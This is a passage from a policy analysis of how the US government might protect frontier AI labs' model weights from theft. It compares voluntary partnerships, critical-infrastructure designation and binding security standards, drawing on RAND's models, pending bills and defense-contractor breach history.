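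A lab that declined a security partnership would lose the warnings and the testing but face no other formal consequence. The country could lose more. Suppose five labs have comparable models, each with a 20 percent yearly chance of theft, and that a partnership cuts a member's chance to 5 percent. With no partnerships, the chance that thieves get at least one model in a year is 67 percent. It falls to 23 percent if all five labs join, but only to 35 percent if one stays out. If thieves then concentrate on that lab and double its risk to 40 percent, the overall chance rises to 51 percent.

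These figures assume that the thefts are independent, but one software flaw could expose several labs. They also assume that members act on what they learn, which a voluntary scheme can't guarantee.

### Why free help may not be enough

Mitch and colleagues, comparing governance models for RAND, rate self-regulation with government collaboration low on security and compliance, and best of all on the burden it places on companies. The ratings are judgments, not measurements, but they fit the companies' incentives. A company will readily accept a free warning about a malicious server, but it has much less reason to follow advice to isolate a network if that would slow its research.

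In the earlier example of two competing labs, each earned $3 billion a year more by racing than by adopting strong security, which cost $2 billion. If the government supplied that security for free, each lab would still earn $1 billion more by racing, because strong security would still slow it down.

The government could sometimes persuade a lab to protect its models by sharing secret intelligence. A lab in the example initially expects to lose $4 billion a year to theft. If security were free, it would protect its models whatever its rival did once it expected to lose more than $5 billion. A convincing briefing about a planned attack might therefore achieve more than a subsidy. It would do less if the thief were an intelligence service that meant to use the model quietly, since the lab itself would lose little.

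Partnerships have advantages over rules. They can start within weeks, and agencies can change what they offer as attackers change their methods. A lab may also be more candid with testers who can't fine it. Voluntary help is therefore a good way to find weaknesses, but it does little to make a lab fix them when the fix is expensive or would slow the lab down.

### What would show that a partnership worked

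The number of companies enrolled or warnings sent would measure only a partnership's activity. The absence of known thefts would be slightly better evidence that the partnership prevented theft, but still weak, because three years without a known theft would be likely with or without partnerships. In the five-lab example, if the public learns of one theft in five, the chance of three years without a publicly known theft would be 54 percent with no partnerships and 86 percent if all five labs had joined.

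Repeated attack exercises would be much better evidence. The NSA could test a lab when it joined and again a year later, using equally skilled testers under the same restrictions. It would record how long the testers took to reach a planted file, whether the lab noticed them, and how many flaws from the first test remained unfixed. Because labs improve their security anyway, the agency should compare early members with labs that joined later. A lab that fixed only the holes the first team used might still fail against a second team that tried another route.

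Someone outside the partnership would have to see the results, since the agency and the lab both have reasons to report success. Secrecy is already a problem with model testing. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. The NSA couldn't safely publish a list of a lab's weaknesses, but it could give the full results to the congressional intelligence committees and publish totals, such as the share of serious flaws labs fixed within 90 days.

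## Designating frontier AI as critical infrastructure

A voluntary partnership lasts only as long as both sides want it, so some people want the president to designate frontier AI as critical infrastructure, the legal category that includes power plants, banks and water systems. Designation would give the labs a lead agency and a protected way to share information with it, but would not by itself require them to secure anything.

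### What a designated industry gets

Under 42 U.S.C. 5195c, a 2001 law, systems and assets count as critical infrastructure if their "incapacity or destruction" would do debilitating harm to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The law doesn't name industries, but presidents do, most recently in NSM-22, a memorandum President Biden signed in April 2024. The memorandum lists 16 sectors and gives each a lead agency, formally called a sector risk management agency.

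| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security, mostly through CISA | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security and the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security and Transportation | Transportation systems |
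| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture, and Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

A lead agency coordinates and advises its sector. For most of the past 20 years, it did so through two councils, one made up of government officials and the other run by companies in the sector, according to Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Trump administration abruptly ended the legal framework for these councils in March 2025, which alarmed infrastructure operators. In July 2026 the administration introduced a replacement called ANCHOR-CI, which will last at least two years. CISA now appoints the members, and key meetings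 are exempt from public transparency laws, according to CyberScoop. A lab could therefore discuss its weaknesses frankly in those meetings, but only if CISA appointed it as a member.

Most sectors also have an information sharing and analysis center, through which companies warn each other about attacks. ND-ISAC is the center for defense firms. An industry can set one up without being designated critical infrastructure.

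Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, says in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that designated industries get incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence, often for free. The Department of Homeland Security can also sponsor security clearances for their key staff. That would help a lab that can't get a facility clearance because it has no classified contract.

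Designation also brings one real duty, which hasn't taken effect yet. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered companies to report a serious breach to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finalize it. A Federal Register (2026) notice then scheduled town hall meetings for June on refining the rule's scope and burden. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House on October 1 and was still there on November 10. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report.

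The 2024 draft reporting rule covered most large companies in any of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so a big lab might have to report as an information technology company even without a new designation. The draft also counted a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident, which would presumably include stolen weights. The 72-hour reporting deadline is much stricter than the 15 days Anthropic suggested in its own framework, though a lab couldn't report a theft it hadn't detected.

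### Where the binding rules come from

Designation requires a company to do very little beyond reporting breaches. Grid operators follow mandatory security standards because Congress made them enforceable in 2005, and nuclear plants follow theirs because the Atomic Energy Act puts them under a regulator. In July 2023, Congress let the program that set security standards for high-risk chemical sites expire. The chemical industry remained critical infrastructure, but CISA lost its power to inspect the sites or order improvements. Defense contractors have their own critical infrastructure sector, but their security duties come from their contracts and the rules for classified information.

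NSM-22 was an attempt to change this. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure*, it acknowledges that voluntary approaches have not worked well enough and that mandatory minimum requirements are necessary. But a memorandum can't give agencies new powers over companies. NSM-22 could only direct agencies to make more use of the powers Congress had already granted, and Congress has granted none that covers the weights of a commercial model.

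The memorandum's future is uncertain. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of federal infrastructure policies, including NSM-22, and called on states to take more responsibility. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reported that the policy documents the order required were still not available a year later. No replacement seems to have appeared since, and officials still work with the same 16 sectors, so NSM-22 apparently remains in force. The lead agencies would keep their role even if it were repealed, because Congress wrote that role into law in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021.

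### A new sector, a subsector or a list of companies

The fullest case for a new sector is ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August. Its AI sector would take in the labs, their data centers, the makers of AI chips and the platforms that serve models to customers. The report applies a four-part test that CISA drew up for new sectors:

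- The candidate must be a coherent group of assets that serve a common function.
- Disrupting it must do debilitating harm.
- Existing rules and institutions must be failing to manage its risks.
- It must stand to gain from the coordination that designation brings.

Biden's officials did not add two other candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy, when they revised the list in 2024. They thought the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough and space was already too embedded in other sectors for a separate one to make sense. ARI argues that AI is different because no existing regulator matches its risks and because it faces unusual threats, such as poisoned training data and stolen weights. The argument about threats is reasonable. But the objection to a space sector applies at least as strongly to AI, and ARI's own evidence describes at length how deeply AI is embedded in finance,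 energy and government.

A new sector would also need a lead agency. Hayden, who saw the attempts to create a space sector, predicts that agencies would fight over who leads, because they all have to agree. ARI prefers CISA, which already runs eight sectors, although Commerce and Treasury have had more say over AI under Trump. CISA may not be ready. In September it still had hundreds of critical jobs to fill while finishing the reporting rule and setting up the new councils, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

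Putting the labs in a subsector of information technology would avoid much of this dispute, because CISA already leads that sector. Hayden expects at least frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, and thinks they could be added to an existing sector such as information technology. The labs arguably belong there already, because they sell software over the internet. A subsector would mainly give them their own council, where they could focus on their own problems, such as stolen weights.

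The narrowest option is to name individual companies. NSM-22 created a category of "systemically important entities," whose failure would do unusually widespread damage. These entities would get priority for intelligence and technical help, and probably face more regulation in return, according to *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A 2013 Obama order set up a similar list but excluded commercial software products and consumer internet services. ARI wants the government to name such entities within its proposed AI sector. ANCHOR-CI may already offer a faster way, since Hayden says it lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors.

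A list of companies suits frontier AI best, because only a handful hold weights that a state would try hard to steal. A sector as broad as ARI's would put these companies in the same council as chip factories and cloud resellers, which have quite different problems. But one official could use a list to reward or threaten a company.

In 2023, Anthropic proposed less than any of these. It wanted a partnership as close as the one for critical infrastructure, but not the legal status or the duties that might come with it.

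As of December 2026, no agency seems to have designated frontier AI developers as critical infrastructure. The June executive order on AI and hacking did not do so, judging by the summary in Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*. The order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for software flaws, which treats the labs as helping critical infrastructure rather than being part of it.

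Bills in Congress have mostly proposed imposing duties on developers directly instead of designating frontier AI as critical infrastructure. Senator Mark Warner's S.5061 would require developers to give the NSA access to frontier models (King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act counts unauthorized access and exfiltration as "critical safety incidents" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026). Neither bill seems to have become law. If Congress were willing to pass either one, it would have little need for the designation.

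### What happened to elections

The federal government designated election systems as critical infrastructure in 2017, and their experience is the best guide to what the labs could expect. In August 2016, while Russian hackers were probing state voter databases, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson asked state officials what they thought of the idea. Johnson later told Congress that the reactions ranged from neutral to negative. The Constitution largely leaves it to the states to run elections, and officials feared that federal help would turn into federal regulation. Georgia's secretary of state, Brian Kemp, suggested that Washington might use security as a pretext for federalizing elections.

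Johnson went ahead on January 6, 2017, two weeks before leaving office. He announced that election infrastructure was now a subsector of government facilities, a change he made without an act of Congress. The designation covered voting machines, voter databases, polling places and the sites where officials count votes. Johnson said it was not a federal takeover and did not change who ran elections. The National Association of Secretaries of State passed a resolution against the designation the next month, but the Trump administration kept the designation in place.

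The help came months after the announcement. A government council made up mostly of state and local officials first met that October. An information-sharing center for elections, the EI-ISAC, opened in early 2018, and all 50 states joined it. Homeland Security scanned election websites for flaws and sponsored security clearances for senior state officials. In March 2018 Congress gave the states $380 million for election security, but the spending law that provided it did not depend on the designation. For several years the fear of a federal takeover looked misplaced, because states accepted the services they wanted and no federal official gained the power to tell them how to count votes.

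In early 2025 the second Trump administration put some of CISA's election staff on leave and stopped funding the EI-ISAC, which then closed. The designation stayed in place, so it evidently did not guarantee any particular help, and states had no legal claim to the support they lost. In September 2026 Homeland Security published a plan that restored some of that support, offering states free scanning and threat information for the midterm elections.

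The old fear also gained some support in March 2025, when Trump signed an executive order directing officials to keep noncitizens out of the administration of federal elections, as far as the law permits, for as long as election infrastructure remains designated. The 2001 statute has no rule about who may work in a designated industry, so the designation may add no legal power. But a president had supported a citizenship rule by citing a status that began as an offer of help. That kind of rule would hurt AI labs the most, and private companies have much weaker grounds for resisting than states, which can invoke the Constitution against federal interference in their elections.

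### Whether a lab is vital enough

The legal test would probably not stop a president who wanted to designate the labs, because officials have applied it loosely. By 2006, the government's national database of important assets had grown to 77,069 entries, including petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is harder to say whether losing a frontier lab would be debilitating.

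The export order of June 2026 kept ordinary customers from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about two and a half weeks. The country suffered nothing close to debilitating harm, partly because customers could switch to another lab's models or to Anthropic's older ones. This is fairly good evidence that losing one lab's newest models for a short time does not meet the statutory test. It is weaker evidence about a long outage, or one that hit every lab at once.

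ARI's evidence of dependence is also weaker than it looks. Several of its examples are older kinds of machine learning, such as the fraud detection banks have used for more than a decade. Those systems would keep working if OpenAI went offline. ARI is more convincing about shared weaknesses. Many products run on a few companies' models, so a fault or back door in one model could affect every product built on it.

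The case for designating data centers is stronger than for the models. Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and a similar strike on an American site could take down many services besides AI. Companies are also growing more dependent on the models as they use them for more of their work. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management center, expects that OpenAI, Anthropic and data center operators will eventually be designated. The leading labs together may already meet the test for designation, though a single lab probably doesn't yet.

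### Outages and thefts need different defenses

The legal test for critical infrastructure is how much harm would follow if a system stopped working. Even if the labs pass that test, it doesn't address theft, because a lab still works after a spy copies its model weights. A state might use the stolen model to attack the power grid, but the vital system would then be the grid, which is already on the list of critical infrastructure.

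Designating frontier AI as critical infrastructure could lead to advice that makes a lab's models easier to steal. The Congressional Research Service describes a long shift in infrastructure policy toward resilience, which means building in enough redundancy that no single part is critical. For a lab, that means storing its models in more places so that customers can still use them if one data center fails. But every extra copy of the weights gives spies another target, so protecting against theft requires keeping fewer copies. An agency that judged a lab by its uptime might push it to keep more.

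The defense industrial base shows that the critical infrastructure framework can be used against spies. Its lead agency, the Pentagon, worries at least as much about China copying a missile design as about a factory shutting down, and the NSA's free services for contractors reflect that concern about theft. A lead agency for AI could give theft the same priority, but it would have to rely on persuasion because it would lack the contracts the Pentagon uses to impose its rules.

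Designation could also give the government more leverage over a lab in a dispute. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February, defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, so officials could cite a lab's designation if they tried to use the act against it. ARI also wants the lead agency to coordinate powers under the act, but to secure supply chains and speed up construction.

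Election officials waited nine months for their first council meeting and more than a year for their information-sharing center, so even a quick designation might not help a lab for several generations of models. Of the measures in the package, the clearances and the legal protection for companies that share information would do the most to prevent theft. The legal protection is in doubt. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that infrastructure operators asked Congress in November to renew the main information-sharing law for another ten years. Congress could use a renewal to name frontier labs as eligible for both clearances and legal protection, without deciding whether they are infrastructure.

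## Binding security standards and how they would be enforced

Designating the labs as critical infrastructure would still let each one decide how well to guard its weights, but a binding standard would not. Someone would have to write the standard, check whether labs met it and punish those that didn't. A 2025 RAND study by Mitch and colleagues describes in detail how such a regime might look.

### RAND's three models

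The researchers examined eight sets of American security rules. Two cover defense contractors, and the others cover chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear reactors, cloud services, health records and payment cards. Between January and March 2025 they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. A new administration had just taken office, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk.

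The researchers concluded that a regime needs an overseer with enough authority and skill, clear requirements, a reliable way to check compliance, and consequences that companies want to avoid. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied. The researchers could not tell which regime produced the best security, because regulated companies publish so little about how well they are protected. They based their advice on how the regimes operate rather than on how many attacks the regimes stopped.

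The strictest of the proposed approaches is a law that would cover every developer of high-risk models and create a new institute in the Commerce Department. Among other requirements, developers would have to protect against attacks by nation-states.

The second model would cover only developers that want to sell to federal agencies. It would extend FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for government use. An outside assessor would check each developer, and the government could withdraw its approval. A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 takes a similar but milder approach. It would have the defense secretary set reporting requirements and write voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

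Under the third model, an industry consortium would write the rules, outside auditors would check members, and a public registry would list certified companies. Joining would be voluntary, but a member that broke the rules could lose its certificate.

The study rates these models and a fourth option, self-regulation with government help:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
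|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments. The top rating describes what a law with strong powers could achieve, but a new agency might use those powers badly or not at all. The researchers recommend no single approach. They think the choice should depend on how dangerous the AI models are and how far market incentives already protect them.

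### One lab under the strictest model

The steps below are RAND's, but the lab, here called Northgate, and the details are invented.

Northgate plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It registers the model with the new institute and submits an assessment of its own security. The institute assigns the model to a risk tier based on the computing power used to train it. RAND's framework allows for several tiers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, starts at 10^26 operations, so it would cover Northgate's model, which would use three times as many.

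Northgate then submits a security plan. It lists every place that will store the weights, everyone who can read them, the cap on outgoing data and the cloud company that owns the machines. Inspectors visit to check whether the servers match the plan. They pick machines at random and try to open the weights with one employee's login, which should fail if Northgate enforces two-person approval.

Later, government hackers attack without telling the security team when. They get in through a maintenance contractor's account and reach a planted file of fake weights nine days later. The first alarm goes off on the twelfth day. The institute orders Northgate to submit a corrective plan and fix the weakness within 60 days. Meanwhile, the lab files quarterly risk reports, and the law protects employees who report other problems.

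If Northgate misses the deadline, the institute can fine it, then publish its failure, and finally suspend its operations. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which describes the July version of the bill, gives a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day. A lab with Anthropic's revenue takes in that much in about eight minutes.

In the earlier game between two labs, racing without strong security was worth $3 billion a year to each. A single violation fined at $1 million a day would cost Northgate $365 million a year, so it would pay the fine and keep racing. Nine simultaneous violations would cost about $3.3 billion a year, enough to deter it. The penalty would depend on whether an unprotected network legally counted as one violation or as one for every unprotected server. A maximum fine of 5 percent of yearly revenue would avoid this problem, since it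 would be about $3.4 billion for a lab of Anthropic's size.

Those figures assume that inspectors always catch the violation. If they caught it half the time, the fine would have to be twice as large. Suspension would hurt more, at about $184 million in lost revenue a day, but it would also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, so officials might hesitate to use it except in an emergency. They could instead order a lab to move its weights off an unsafe site, or to stop training there, while its existing products stayed on sale.

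### Whether computing power still tracks risk

Regulators like thresholds based on training computation because a lab knows how much it will use before training starts. Nobody can fully test a model's capabilities until it is finished, and by then its weights have needed protection for months.

But the amount of computation becomes a worse measure of a model's ability every year. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance every eight months. If that continues, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched with 10^25 in about 27 months, and a fixed threshold would miss models as capable as those it was written to cover. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would then cover many companies whose models were no longer unusual.

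Later training also complicates the count of training operations. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, as cheap compared with the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that initial training costs. A company could use little computation of its own to make a model with public weights much better at hacking. Distillation can likewise transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one. A rule would have to specify whether the earlier model's operations count toward the total.

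The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by also considering companies' finances. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the July bill put its heavier duties on "large" developers, those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. These tests identify companies that can afford security, but they don't measure danger either.

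The choice of threshold matters mainly for the companies just behind the leading labs, since the leading labs would exceed any plausible threshold. The amount of computation used to train a model could determine whether its developer has to register, and tests of the finished model could then move it up or down a tier.

### Examiners inside the company

The unsigned November 2026 proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would classify models by hazard instead of computation. Its scale follows the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and health officials' grades for laboratories that handle pathogens. Within six months, NIST, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Each level would have required safeguards.

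A team of federal examiners would work inside each company that develops the most advanced models. They would have full access to the company's buildings and models, and would check whether the safeguards fit the danger and protect the models from theft. They would not oversee content moderation or business decisions.

The framework points out that the Pentagon already stations Defense Contract Management Agency staff in contractors' factories. They mostly check that the government is getting what it paid for, so they are a better precedent for having officials on site than for guarding a company's own secrets. The framework is instead modeled on the examiners at large banks and nuclear plants, who enforce rules on companies that sell to the public.

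Resident examiners would catch problems that occasional inspections can miss, because a lab can tidy up before a visit and its network may look quite different a month later. An examiner who works there every day can see whether engineers routinely ask for exceptions to the two-person rule, and would see a new research cluster before the lab moved weights onto it.

Bank supervision shows that examiners can find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had found weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Examiners can also come to share the outlook of the people they work beside, or hope for a job with them. Rotating the teams every couple of years and sending serious findings straight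 to the regulator's headquarters would help, although rotation would leave examiners knowing less about the company.

Three bills in Congress take different approaches to this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would check the labs | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
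| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A developer would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with a Republican sponsor. The Commerce Department could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, or about three generations of models at the recent pace of releases. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California has separately proposed independent monitors in the labs and emergency shutdowns.

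Private verifiers could start sooner than a new federal workforce, and the labs have already agreed to hire outside safety auditors this year. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can favor a lenient one. More than 100 signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want evaluators who have no other significant business with the labs, keep control over what they publish and never accept payment that depends on their findings. They also want several evaluator organizations inside each company, free to disagree in public. The condition on public disagreement would need to change for security work, because a published dispute about a lab's defenses could help an attacker.

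Qualified auditors and reliable audit methods are also in short supply. In a paper on auditing frontier AI, Brundage (2026) finds that outsiders can't reliably check the labs' claims about safety and security. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that OpenAI's June blueprint for federal rules relies on audit methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet. If a law required audits before anyone knew how to do them well, the resulting certificates would be weak evidence that labs were secure.

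### What happened with defense contractors

Defense contractors have had binding security rules for decades, so their record is the most direct test of whether such rules stop states.

In 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the design and electronics of the F-35 fighter. A frontier model's weights are roughly the same size. The most sensitive material, including the flight controls, was reportedly on computers with no internet connection, and the intruders don't seem to have reached it. In 2016 another thief took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 and other military equipment from an Australian subcontractor with about 50 employees. American arms export rules covered the data, but only one person ran the company's computers, and some systems still had default passwords such as "guest".

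The 2009 theft is weak evidence about today's cybersecurity clause, because the Pentagon introduced the first version in 2013. A later theft is more relevant because it came after the end of 2017, the deadline for contractors to put the NIST security requirements in place. In January and February 2018, according to the *Washington Post*, Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes from a Navy contractor, including plans for a supersonic missile that submarines could fire at ships. The contractor had kept this highly sensitive material on an unclassified network.

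The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were not consistently meeting the security requirements in their contracts. Auditors found weaknesses in basics such as multifactor login and strong passwords. The contractors had promised to meet the requirements, but for the most part nobody had checked whether they did.

A contractor's reported security can differ widely from its actual security. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 on the Pentagon's scale, which runs from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. It corrected the figure only in June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it, and paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case. An insider had reported the company, which supports RAND's inclusion of whistleblower protections.

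CMMC was supposed to replace contractors' promises with inspections. The Pentagon simplified the program in 2021, finished the main rule in October 2024 and began putting it into contracts in November 2025. It suspended the second phase eight months later.

The record does not show that the rules are useless, because the public almost never hears about failed thefts and nobody knows how much more spies would have taken without the rules. Most of the known losses came from unclassified networks, whose rules require only about SL3 security, which RAND would not expect to stop state hackers. Isolated networks seem to have done better in the F-35 case, though thefts from classified systems are less likely to become public.

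The ordinary contractor standard alone would therefore probably not protect the labs' weights from China. Checking compliance should at least be easier than it is for the Pentagon, because there are so few frontier labs. But their data suppliers and cloud hosts would also need checking, since the Australian theft shows that data can be stolen through a small supplier nobody checks, even when the rules for the main company are strict.

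### Too few inspectors and outdated rules

Experience in other industries shows that enforcement of security rules can weaken after the rules take effect. The federal office that enforces the privacy and security of health records lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and was down to 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose sharply. In 2024 an inspector general found its audits too narrow to judge whether hospitals and insurers were protecting electronic records. FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, took so long that some agencies used services it had not approved.

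These offices were overwhelmed because they had so many organizations to cover. Putting 20 examiners in each of six labs would require 120 people. At $400,000 each, they would cost $48 million a year, which the labs could pay through a fee. Recruiting them would be harder than funding them, because the government would need people who understand both state espionage and AI data centers, and the labs want to hire the same people.

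Rules also become outdated. Homeland Security did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them. AI labs could have the same problem within a year. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the goals into law and letting an agency revise the detailed controls without a full rulemaking each time, as long as companies had a chance to object.

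It is hard to decide who should write the controls. Industry groups know their own systems but may write lenient rules for themselves. An industry council drafted the electric grid's standards, and a review found that they left out some recommended cybersecurity practices. The NSA knows more than anyone in industry about how states attack. Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young have introduced a bill that would direct the NSA to write security guidance for advanced AI (Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*). The guidance would not be binding, but a regulator that neither spies nor buys AI could later adopt parts of it and punish violations.

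Fixed costs are also a problem for smaller developers. A company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending test would spend about $333 million a year on AI. A $100 million security program would take 30 percent of that, compared with 0.2 percent for a lab that spends $50 billion. Tiered standards would reduce this burden, because a company with less dangerous models would need only basic protection. A company that moved up a tier could also get a year or two to comply, during which it could rent space in a data center that already met the standard. Weights could be stolen during that time, so the company should have to protect those of its most dangerous model from the start.

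### Standards for defenses that don't exist yet

Mitch and colleagues don't list the controls their regimes would require. They expect the details to be worked out as the field matures, and several parts of their strictest model depend on standards that NIST hasn't written. A regulator could draw up a reasonable list for SL3 today but would still be guessing at one for SL5.

Security rules can be prescriptive or outcome-based. A prescriptive rule might require administrators to log in again every hour. An inspector can check that easily, but a lab can comply and still be insecure. An outcome-based rule might require that no single employee be able to copy the weights, and let the lab decide how to ensure it. The chemical program used 18 performance standards of this kind, with no fixed list of equipment. Outcome-based rules suit SL5 better because the law could state the goal before anyone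 knew the best way to reach it.

The difficulty then is proving that a lab has met the goal. The obvious method is to test its security with mock attacks. In the 1990s, mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses in nearly half of the security exercises at American nuclear plants, even though the plants knew the dates months in advance. A review of the plants' paperwork would presumably have made their security look better than it was.

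But a few failed attacks are weak evidence that a lab is secure. If government hackers try three times to steal a lab's weights and fail each time, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 63 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After ten failures, the upper limit is still 26 percent. These limits assume that the attempts are independent and that the testers are as good as the spies. A single success is far more informative, because it shows a specific weakness that the lab can fix. Regulators should therefore use the tests to find violations, and should be slow to certify a lab as safe just because it passed.

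A law could set a different deadline for each security level. It might require SL3 within months and the SL4 measures that already exist by a set date. For SL5, it might at first require only the slow preparations, such as arranging suitable buildings and ordering secure chips. The regulator could then add binding SL5 controls as they were shown to work. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes a small pilot site that would run finished models under advanced security, to find out what is feasible and what it costs. The regulator could then base the rule on the site's results rather than on experts' guesses.

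Public money would make the strictest requirements easier to justify. In the earlier example of an isolated data center, a mandate alone would cost the lab's owners and customers $7.2 billion a year more than the lab saved. The government could justify a grant for some or all of that amount because most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. It could withhold part of the money until the lab fixed the flaws that government hackers found.
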